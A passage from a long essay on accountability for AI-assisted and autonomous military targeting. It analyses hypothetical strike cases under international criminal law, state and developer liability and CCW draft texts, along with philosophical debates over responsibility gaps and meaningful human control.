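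Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Douer and Meyer describe the "double bind" of an operator who has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. An officer who may reject a target only after proving that it is civilian is in a similar position, since the evidence will often be missing. A reviewer who can stop a strike because they don't know enough has much more control. Without that power, the reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. Hudson points out that the Pentagon also has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm, so strikes on the next list of targets may go ahead even then.

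Defenders of these systems reply that unaided humans make terrible mistakes too. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target, and the crew of the Vincennes made their mistake even though their computer was right. At Minab, the classification was already years out of date when Maven received it, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. If software makes fewer mistakes per target than the analysts it replaces, a rule that slows it down could lead to more civilian deaths.

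More human involvement may not always make targeting safer. We can't say whether Lavender's reported 10% error rate was worse than the alternative without the same figure for officers working by hand. But the number of mistakes also depends on the number of strikes. If software halves the error rate and lets an army attack five times as many targets, the army hits two and a half times as many wrong ones. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. They could instead use the time saved to check a shorter list, with software designed to find reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, cited by AhlulBayt News Agency, argues that reducing civilian casualties requires tools built for that purpose, and that faster targeting without proper review may only speed up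 existing errors.

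## Who can be held legally responsible in borderline cases

When an attack kills the wrong people, a commander who set limits for a searching munition and an analyst who approved a proposed target can both say they meant to hit someone else. If true, that is a good defence to most war crimes charges. But lawyers can also pursue a superior who failed to stop a crime, the state, and the companies that built the weapon or the software. Two hypothetical cases show how far each of these parties can be held responsible.

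In the bus case, an army sends the search munition from the earlier example over two square kilometres of open country for ten minutes. A scout saw enemy armoured vehicles there that morning, and a lawyer has approved the limits. The munition, which has no data link, mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle and kills twelve passengers. The commander knew from the munition's 0.2% error rate that the risk of such a mistake was about 1%.

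In the house case, software proposes a house as an enemy command post. An analyst reads the summary for twenty seconds and approves it, and an aircraft bombs the house, killing six people. The enemy had left a year earlier and a family had moved in, which a recent photograph in another database would have shown. Everyone in the analyst's unit knows that about one in ten of the software's proposals is wrong.

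### What the person meant to hit

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The crime is complete even if nobody dies, so the prosecutor mainly has to prove what the accused was trying to hit. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge for a crime. Under it, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the Lubanga case in 2014, the ICC's appeal judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty.

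Neither case meets this test. The commander wanted to destroy armoured vehicles and thought a mistake very unlikely. The analyst believed that the house was a command post. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent. The shortness of the review may therefore help the analyst, who never learned anything that would have made the approval a crime.

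A separate crime covers attacks on real military targets that cause too much civilian harm, but the attacker must know that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who expects a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle does not know that the attack will cause such harm.

The result might differ if recklessness were enough. Roughly, people are reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without justification. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I. Some lawyers think the ICC should follow that reading. Others reply that the Rome Statute uses "intentionally" where the protocol uses "wilfully", and that Article 30 excludes recklessness unless another provision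 allows it.

In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the crime of attacking civilians, Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, focused on people who use such a weapon knowing that it might hit civilians but not wanting it to. The size of the responsibility gap depends largely on whether the crime covers that state of mind. If it covers only people who want to hit civilians, or are practically certain that they will, it excludes most people who deploy an unreliable weapon and hope it won't hit civilians.

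A recklessness standard would make a difference in the house case. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the analyst was reckless, because the analyst knew there was a 10% chance that the proposal was wrong and could have removed most of that risk in a few minutes. The standard wouldn't make a difference in the bus case, because the commander took a small risk after doing what was feasible to reduce it. The same commander might well be reckless in searching two hundred square kilometres, where the risk was about 70%, but that is still some way short of virtual certainty.

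Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted. He is probably right about the commander in the bus case. He also observes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a category of target and not a victim, but that wouldn't be a defence by itself. Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, didn't choose his victims either when he ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the rockets, which carried cluster munitions, could not hit a particular target from where they were fired. It treated their use against a crowded city as evidence that he was attacking civilians, and convicted him. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against somebody who sent a munition set to attack "everything" into an inhabited town.

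Armies can also punish carelessness under national military law. In 2002 an American pilot in Afghanistan bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise and killed four of them. The US Air Force first charged the pilot with manslaughter, then handled the case as dereliction of duty and imposed a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700. An army could punish the analyst in the same way, but the victims' families would have to rely on the army that killed their relatives to do so.

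### Superiors who fail to stop a crime

Command responsibility looks better suited to careless supervision. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence and much easier to prove than intent.

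The more lenient test for superiors applies only if a prosecutor first proves, under the stricter test, that a subordinate committed a crime. A munition can't commit one because it has no intent. In the house case, the analyst is a human subordinate, but if the analyst honestly believed that the house was a command post, the analyst committed no crime under the Rome Statute. The superior who allowed twenty seconds for each review is then not liable for failing to prevent one.

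Command responsibility works when people misuse the weapon. If a crew deliberately sends munitions at a market and the general hears about it and does nothing, the crew has committed a crime and the general may be liable for it. Liability also depends on the commander's power to intervene. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do about troops in another country. A commander whose munition is out of contact after launch can no longer prevent the strike, but had ample power to do so beforehand.

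Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic argued in 2016 that requiring meaningful human control would close the accountability gap. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control. In the bus case, for example, if an operator recognised the bus over a data link and let the attack continue, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of a crime. But if the picture was blurred, or there was too little time to react, the operator would have the same defence as the analyst. More control makes liability more likely mainly because it gives someone more knowledge, but a person can take part in the decision without learning much.

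### The state

A state can be responsible even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The usual statement of the rules is the articles the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations.

Attributing an attack to a state is usually simple. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever a state's own organ does counts as an act of the state, whether a person or a machine performed the final step. Armed forces are a state organ, so both attacks are attributable. An attack by a militia is much harder to attribute. Nayak and colleagues note that the International Court of Justice, in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, required "effective control" of the operation and held that financing and equipping fighters, and even selecting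 their targets, was not enough. A government that gives autonomous munitions to a friendly militia may therefore avoid responsibility for a particular strike.

The next step is to find a breach, and here the state's responsibility does depend on something like fault. Humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but they can do that and still be wrong. The army in the house case skipped an easy check, so it probably breached that duty. The army in the bus case checked the area, kept the search small and had tested the weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can itself breach the rule against attacking civilians. If it can't, the state in the bus case has probably done nothing unlawful and owes the families nothing.

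Even when a breach is clear, victims may find no court that will hear their claim. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. National courts generally can't try another state for what its armed forces do in war, as the same court confirmed in 2012 when it ruled against Italy for allowing claims over German crimes in the Second World War. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that autonomous weapons raise concerns about the right to a remedy, a human right that victims have separately from any criminal trial.

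Victims sometimes receive compensation through political action. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. A commission that the UN Security Council set up after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait paid out $52.4 billion in compensation. But Iraq had lost a war and, unlike Russia and the United States, had no veto on the Council.

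### Developers and manufacturers

The ICC can try people but not companies. Under the Rome Statute, a programmer is liable for assisting a crime only if they helped "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Few programmers want their product to kill civilians, and in both cases there is probably no crime to assist.

Victims might sue instead. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held in Boyle v. United Technologies that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The maker of the search munition has told the army about the 0.2% error rate, so this defence would probably protect it from claims over the bus. The maker could lose the defence if it had concealed a worse figure, but American courts can also dismiss such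 claims because the harm arose from combat. Relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system, and a federal appeals court threw out the whole case on that ground in 1992.

According to a May 2026 Lieber Institute article, the US position is that accountability stays with commanders, operators "and those who design or approve the systems". This is hard to reconcile with the protection that American courts give to the companies that design such systems. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the September 2026 experts' report for also assigning technology companies no responsibility, and wants a treaty to make them liable. Such a treaty would have to address shared fault, since in the house case the software company can argue that the army supplied an outdated address and chose to give its analysts twenty seconds.

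| Route | The bus | The house |
|---|---|---|
| War crime requiring intent | No, the commander aimed at military vehicles | Probably not, the analyst believed the target was military |
| War crime if recklessness is enough | No, the risk was small and the precautions reasonable | Possibly, the analyst knew the error rate and skipped an easy check |
| Command responsibility | No, a munition cannot commit a crime | Only if the analyst committed one |
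| State responsibility | The attack is attributable, but there may be no breach | Attributable and probably a breach, but perhaps no court to hear the claim |
| Developers and manufacturers | Unlikely if they disclosed the error rate | Unlikely unless they hid a fault |

### Accidents with ordinary weapons

Governments that think existing law is sufficient can point out that a human gunner might have hit the same bus. Criminal law deliberately excuses soldiers' honest mistakes, because no army could fight if every wrong judgement under fire led to prison. On this view, the column for the bus is empty because the strike was an accident, not because the law has a gap.

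Many deaths caused by ordinary weapons never lead to a prosecution. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. A military investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but the US command did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges. The Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. People selected the target in both attacks, so meaningful human control would not by itself have led to a prosecution.

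Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from AI itself. For Filler, the main danger is that decision-makers treat a machine's output as relieving them of moral responsibility. This argument fits the house case well. Someone chose to buy software with a 10% error rate and to allow twenty seconds for each review, and an army could make that person answerable without waiting for a new treaty.

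It describes the bus case less well, at least if we look at one attack at a time. If the army launches five hundred such attacks, it should expect about six mistaken strikes, and the chance of none is roughly 0.2%. The ministry that bought the munitions can be virtually certain that some of them will hit civilian vehicles, although no commander is certain of it on any particular day. Artillery also predictably kills civilians over a whole war, but a ministry that buys autonomous munitions has a tested error rate and chooses how often to run the risk. The law of war crimes is poorly suited to this kind of knowledge because liability depends on what someone intended in a particular attack.

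Evidence is also harder to get when a munition searches for targets on its own, as in the reported test near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the experts' report fails to close the enforcement gap for weapons in such unobserved environments. This point does not depend on his broader claim that the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction". That claim seems overstated, since in every case so far somebody deliberately chose to launch the weapon.

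When software proposes targets, it can be hard to establish why a target was attacked, even if a person approved every strike. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that the law assumes an attacker can state the factual basis for believing a target was military, and that opaque recommendations take this basis away. A court may learn only that the analyst trusted the software, which makes it harder to prove what the analyst knew. This might help a claim against the state, however, because an army that can't explain why it thought a house was military has trouble showing that it verified the target.

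### How a swarm divides a decision

Both invented cases involve one weapon and one strike, but with a swarm it can be unclear which decision to investigate. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli, who writes on the governance of autonomous systems, examines the rule by which a group of drones turns many sensor readings into one action. Engineers and commanders set that rule before the swarm flies.

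Oktenli describes three designs for groups of drones. In the first, the group attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met. In the second, the operation counts as a success if enough drones reach their targets, so the conduct of a single drone reveals little about whether the operation was lawful. In the third, one drone leads and the others follow. This makes the decision easier to find, but a leader that makes a mistake or is deceived by an enemy misdirects the whole group.

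The chance of a mistaken attack depends on the rule the drones use to decide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three drones examine the bus and each has a 0.2% chance of mistaking it for a target, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the chance of an attack is 0.002³, or less than one in a hundred million. If any one of them can start the attack, the chance is about 0.6%. If the leader decides alone, it is 0.2%, but all three warheads may hit the bus. In practice, drones that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake, so requiring agreement would reduce the risk much less than the first figure suggests.

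Oktenli considers responsibility relatively easy to trace when every member must agree, because a commander can point to explicit human confirmations. But this only holds if people actually gave those confirmations. Three machines that agree may be more accurate than one, but still no person has looked at the target. In the leader design, Oktenli would ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do. Someone who did understand may know more, and so be more legally exposed, than anyone in the supposedly clearer design where every member must agree.

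Oktenli also draws on a 2022 SIPRI study by Vincent Boulanin, which gave four reasons why accountability is difficult. The law is unsettled, unpredictable software worsens old disputes over blame, many people contribute to the outcome, and a commander may not be able to foresee what the system will do. Oktenli thinks only the last is partly an engineering problem. But the choice among the three designs is also an engineering choice, and it affects how many people share the decision.

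Oktenli takes a position between the two camps, concluding that the law doesn't need rewriting but that states have to apply it earlier, when they review a new weapon, by establishing where a human judgement sits in each mode of operation. They should also keep records that nobody can alter. Even perfect records can mislead, because an enemy who slowly feeds a swarm false information can leave logs that look orderly. An investigator could know exactly what the drones detected and still be wrong about what was there.

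### Making the state pay without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in a 2016 article, *War Torts*. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon may do something that looks like a war crime, such as shooting down a passenger jet, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In her view, states should be accountable for such violations even though no one is guilty of a crime.

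That version still concerned serious violations of humanitarian law, so it might not have covered the bus. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Under this broader proposal, the families would have to show that the army's munition killed their relatives, but not that anyone was careless.

A 1972 treaty provides a precedent by making a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. Nayak and colleagues have drafted a similar clause for autonomous cyber weapons, which would make a state responsible for harm within the limits it had authorised, whether or not a person took part in the targeting decision. If this clause applied to the munition, the fact that the bus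 was inside the approved limits would count against the state. Under present law, that fact is the state's best defence.

A duty to pay would also change what armies buy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state owes $1 million for each civilian death. A launch with a 1% chance of killing twelve civilians would then cost it $120,000 on average. If a data link costs $20,000 per launch and halves the risk, it saves $60,000 and is worth buying. Under the present rules, the army saves nothing by buying the link if a lawyer considers its precautions adequate without it.

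The main objections are that the states most likely to use these weapons would have to agree to pay, and that a rich one might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. Payment also doesn't identify who was at fault. A state that paid for the house could leave the twenty-second reviews in place and promote whoever introduced them. So the proposal would supplement criminal law where there is a crime and replace it only in cases like the bus. It also wouldn't help prove which state carried out an attack, a problem Nayak and colleagues leave open. They found that the eleven cyber operations they studied had led to almost no compensation, even though the technical evidence of who was behind them was comparatively strong.

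### What the CCW text would add

The experts' text is more modest. The accountability section of the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had five provisions. One repeats the 2019 principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the others, states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and should provide understandable controls, instructions and training. They must also take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and responding to incidents that may involve violations.

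None of these provisions changes the intent required for a war crime or gives victims anywhere to bring a claim. Those on controls and training might still affect later cases. An analyst instructed to "check a recent photograph before approving" will find it harder to explain why there was no check. The duty to investigate could have had a greater effect. The ICRC's study of customary law describes a duty to investigate war crimes, but the draft also covered other possible violations of humanitarian law and would plainly have applied to the case of the house.

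That provision was shortened in the last week of negotiations, according to United Nations transcripts of the sessions. On 3 September 2026, the Chair told delegates that he had kept only "the essence" of it, to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The new version no longer mentioned investigation, reporting or appropriate action. That afternoon, the United Kingdom pointed out that the sentence now lacked an object and suggested that the mechanisms should be "for addressing" incidents. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it didn't consider this a current legal obligation. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", while Panama defended "must". Ukraine had argued earlier in the week that the duty to investigate reflects customary law and is not purely an internal matter.

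The two sides also disagreed about the word "traceable". The United Kingdom explained that engineers generally use it for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its output. This is different from tracing an attack back to a responsible person. Pakistan could not see how accountability was possible without traceability, while Israel and the United States wanted to delete the paragraph that contained the word. Human Rights Watch noted that the adopted text omits it. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said the following week that the text still included measures on responsibility and accountability.

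According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the adoption that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology. Governments have some good reasons for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how a munition recognises tanks could disguise its own. But the secrecy also means that an outside investigator of the bus attack might have to rely on the army's own figure for the error rate.

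The CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, is a stronger model for weapons that strike when nobody is watching. It makes each party responsible for all the mines it uses. The party must record where they are and, after the fighting, clear them or keep civilians out. An equivalent rule for munitions that search for targets could require armies to record each search area, its time limit and the target profile. The accountability section of the December draft did not include such a requirement.

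## Whether moral responsibility survives partial control

Moral blame requires less than a criminal conviction does. A court needs proof of intent to convict the commander in the bus case or the analyst in the house case of a war crime, but people routinely blame each other for carelessness. Somebody may therefore deserve blame even if no court can punish them. Or nobody may deserve it, and better courts couldn't change that.

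The argument for the gloomier possibility has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a wrongful killing only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Meaningful human control secures that control and foresight, but only for weapons and uses that clearly meet the standard.
3. Armies also use weapons in the grey zone, where the standard gives no settled answer.
4. So when one of those weapons wrongly kills someone, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

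Armies clearly use such weapons, but the claim about what the standard secures is weaker. An officer who launches a munition that nobody has tested lacks meaningful control on almost any account, and deserves blame for that reason, much as a drunk driver does. The argument must therefore rest on a narrower kind of case, in which everyone was reasonably careful, their control was still partial, and the weapon killed the wrong person.

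A case can also be unclear simply because "enough control" has no sharp boundary. The commander may then be a borderline case of someone who deserves blame, which is different from deserving none.

### Control set up before launch

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that limits set beforehand keep control and responsibility clear even when nobody can watch the weapon or stop it. He thinks many critics confuse control over a tool with control over everything that follows from using it. Suppose a smart thermostat lets an office cool down because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, and then a colleague arrives who gets ill in cold rooms. The thermostat didn't respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, so it fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. In Wood's view, the owner still controlled the thermostat but forgot about the colleague.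 Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally.

Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations to find its target. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square sends it there at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be working. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the soldier still had meaningful control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters controls the grenade even if a civilian turns out to be inside. Following Sean Welsh, Wood requires people to be in the "policy loop", where they write the weapon's rules, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He also requires that users know the weapon's weaknesses and act in good faith, and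 that the weapon not learn in the field.

Wood's view is convincing where the user knows how the weapon fails, as with the search munition from the earlier sections. A commander who sends it over two hundred square kilometres can foresee a 70% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and so deserves blame when it happens. A commander who sends it over two square kilometres that a scout has checked also has control, but has done little wrong. On Wood's view, hitting the bus was an accident, and nobody has to be to blame for it.

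Unknown defects are the difficult case. Suppose the munition reliably mistakes one model of bus for an armoured vehicle, and a competent testing programme did not include that model. Wood requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. These users didn't, although they took every care to find out. By his test their control was incomplete, yet nobody was at fault.

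Wood is much more critical of software that proposes targets. He calls the anti-tank weapon "will-extending" because the soldier decides what to attack and the weapon carries out the attack. He says decision-support software is often "will-offloading" because the software recommends a target and the person then defers to it. People who only defer become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even though they approve every strike. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a weapon with a human in the loop is under better control than one that nobody supervises.

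Wood considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of targeting software does the same thing as one who sets the limits on a munition. He replies that whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack in advance, including who else might be there. But a tired commander could just as easily skip that thinking and accept a search area that planning software suggested. Wood also admits that an analyst could use the software's target proposals as leads and investigate each one properly. His distinction is a good one, but it separates careful users from careless ones better than it separates munitions from software.

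Johannes Himmelreich reached a similar conclusion about commanders in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and he denies this. A commander who sends soldiers into a town doesn't determine what each of them does there. We still hold the commander responsible for the mission, because the commander could have sent them elsewhere, given them different orders or kept them back. The same reasoning applies to a commander who sends an autonomous weapon.

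Himmelreich also defined the gap more carefully than most. Roughly, a gap exists if a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. By this definition the bus case may contain no gap, because a human gunner who glimpsed the bus through dust and mistook it for an armoured vehicle might also be blameless. But recognition software sometimes makes mistakes that no attentive person would, such as taking a brightly painted bus in full sunlight for a tank. These errors could create a gap, because we would blame a gunner who made them.

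### Commanding a machine

Some military writers would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether people can take responsibility outside real time for weapons that act too fast to follow or too slowly to hold anyone's attention. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want once they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would specify in an "advance control directive" what the weapon may and may not do in situations the commander won't be there to judge.

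Devitt holds that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and are capable of acting on their decision. Signing a directive does not meet these conditions, so commanders would prepare beforehand by rehearsing with the system in simulation, slowed down or sped up until a person can follow each step, and by consulting experts about what might go wrong. A commander who received only part of the relevant information, because somebody wanted the directive signed, would not be responsible for what followed.

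Devitt acknowledges that advance directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence indicates that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course people planned for. Devitt's answer is that people can restrict a machine to a small set of actions, and that the machine will not later depart from what was agreed. That helps with surprises inside the weapon, but many surprises come from outside it, such as a bus on an unexpected route. The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because patients accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts them largely on behalf of strangers. Devitt correctly points out that commanders risk guilt and punishment, but the passengers on the bus face a greater risk.

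Even so, a serious directive would weaken the argument for a responsibility gap, because it would force the commander to foresee more and would leave a record of what the commander foresaw.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base the idea on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army in which a superior states an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. They illustrate it with a fictional robot vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells the vehicle to report back if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%, but the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this partway along.

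Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Wood's defence and the CCW measures both depend on limits that hold when communication fails, and a munition that could stretch its search area by a few per cent for a good reason would not have such limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines and commanders can't trust each other as soldiers do. Such trust is one of the things that make it safe to give a human subordinate this discretion.

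They also say that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people make decisions at every stage up to deployment. But identifying those people doesn't answer Matthias and Sparrow, who doubted that any of them had enough control to deserve blame for a particular death.

### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

The argument for a gap also assumes that having nobody to blame is a serious moral problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller questioned this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers design a bridge to withstand storms up to a certain strength. If they chose that strength sensibly and a far worse storm destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone having done wrong, and we don't conclude that building bridges is unethical.

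Simpson and Müller wanted public authorities to set a similar tolerance for autonomous weapons. When a weapon kills someone wrongly, the maker is at fault if the weapon fell short of the required reliability, and the user is at fault for using it in conditions it wasn't meant for. The authority is at fault if it set the tolerance too low. If none of them did anything wrong, the death is within tolerance and nobody deserves blame.

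Simpson and Müller care most about whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infantry attack on the armoured vehicles in the bus case would have had a 3% chance of killing civilians. The munition, at 1%, is then safer for both the soldiers and the bus passengers. But if infantry would have recognised the bus, and the risk from their attack would have been only 0.1%, the munition makes the passengers ten times as likely to die so that the soldiers can stay out of danger. That looks unfair, however reliable the munition is.

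This reply is strong and fits how we already think about artillery, but it has two weak points. First, the people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for the government that regulates it, whereas the passengers on the bus may get nothing from the attack and have no say in the tolerance. Second, the state that sets the tolerance is generally the one that wants to use the weapon. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, considers present evaluations of military AI easy to game and proposes hostile audits against benchmarks that developers haven't seen, along with a NATO standard. A tolerance checked by tests that an army's suppliers cannot prepare for would deserve more trust, but the passengers would still have no say in it.

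### Accepting blame in advance

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a different way to close the gap, the "moral gambit". They accept that imposing blame on people for a weapon's behaviour they could not have predicted would be unfair, but argue that people can take on that blame voluntarily. Those who design, build or deploy the weapon do everything they can to limit its unwanted effects and, knowing that they cannot foresee all of them, agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever happens.

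The gambit must be a personal choice. Nobody can be ordered to make it, and it doesn't come with a rank. The person who makes it must treat later praise or blame as a judgement on their own character. Taddeo and Blanchard insist on this because an officer who is responsible only on paper makes a convenient scapegoat.

Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for lethal autonomous weapons because it would be a bet with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and using an unpredictable weapon fails to respect that immunity. Even enemy soldiers, who may have given up their right not to be attacked, can expect to be killed only if somebody means to kill them, not because a bet went wrong. The gambit therefore covers only weapons used for non-lethal purposes, such as disabling equipment. The munition in the bus case targets vehicles with crews inside, so they would not let the commander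 accept the blame and launch it.

One can object that an artillery officer also bets with other people's lives. Supporters of the prohibition could answer that a shell is much more predictable than an autonomous weapon, but then the prohibition depends on the weapon's unpredictability, and a well-tested munition used over two square kilometres might be permitted.

A deeper problem is that accepting blame doesn't make a person deserve it. If I promise to take the blame if it rains at your wedding, and it does, I may owe you the cost of a marquee, but the rain isn't my fault. Accepting blame instead creates a duty to come forward, explain and make amends. The same doubt applies to *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, which proposes that when AI influences decisions to go to war, one actor should take responsibility for decisions that another actor or a machine has made.

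### What the technology does to the person

The political theorist Elke Schwarz disputes an assumption behind most of these replies, that a commander first forms a judgement and then uses a machine to carry it out. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that weapons which use AI are networks of sensors, software, screens and people rather than tools, and that these networks shape what the people in them notice, consider and regard as reasonable to do.

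Schwarz's examples include ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let armoured vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews can by hand. Officials stressed that it only presents a list of "objects of interest" and that a soldier chooses from it. Schwarz argues that the soldier still makes a choice, but that the list removes most of the conditions for making a moral one. The software works through far more data than the soldier could, at a speed the soldier can't match, and leaves the soldier with a few options and little time.

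In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) extends the worry to public life, where ethical thinking may decline as it has in warfare at machine speed. Schwarz returned to responsibility in September 2026 with *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs*. The word "responsibility" comes from Latin terms for pledging something in return, so being responsible means answering to the people one's actions affect and treating them as people rather than as data points. Schwarz complains that the large literature on the responsibility gap has not closed the gap in a way that takes this meaning seriously. Much of the work aims to make systems comply with the law, and "responsible AI" has become a loose label that can be used in place of ethical thought.

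If Schwarz is right, Wood's account is flawed, since a weapon can't extend a soldier's will if the planning software has already formed it. The evidence for such strong effects is mixed, though. Lavender's reviewers, as Yuval Abraham's sources described them, fit Schwarz's account well, but the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment who trusted their own eyes too much do not. It is also unclear how far the argument extends. Somebody chose to make ATLAS fast and the list short, and unless technology had formed their judgement too, they can answer for those choices. In that case, the machine's influence on the soldier is a reason to look further up for someone to blame.

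Armies don't always look further up the chain of command when they assign blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to a complex automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-room light went out when the equipment had sent a command to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on them.

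A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who according to the police had been streaming a television show, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had assigned one person to watch the car alone for hours. The driver took more of the blame than the driver's share of the control justified.

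The analyst in the house case is in the same position. The analyst's name is on the approval, but someone else decided on the twenty seconds. Devitt, drawing on Elish, uses the term "cooked apples" for soldiers who have lost the awareness and freedom of action that responsibility requires, though they are neither wicked nor mad. So a procedure that always names someone as responsible may hide a responsibility gap without closing it. The named accountability roles that Chateigner proposes carry this risk, as does accepting the moral gambit, unless the person named also has the power to refuse or stop an attack.

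### Shares of responsibility

We usually blame a teenager less than an adult, and someone acting under pressure less than someone with time to think. The requirement of "enough" control suggests a threshold instead, with no blame below it and full blame above. But Justin Coates and Philip Swenson have argued that guidance control, the idea behind tracking and tracing, comes in degrees, because some people can recognise and act on reasons better than others. If blame varies with control, an analyst with some control over a strike may deserve some blame for it.

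Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, combines this with a theory of collective responsibility. He agrees that unpredictability reduces control, but says it doesn't necessarily remove it. In his main example, which involves an ordinary drone, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each of them aims for the man to die if and only if he is known to be planting a bomb, and none of them could achieve this alone. Miller calls this a joint action, in which each person is individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible with the others for the killing.

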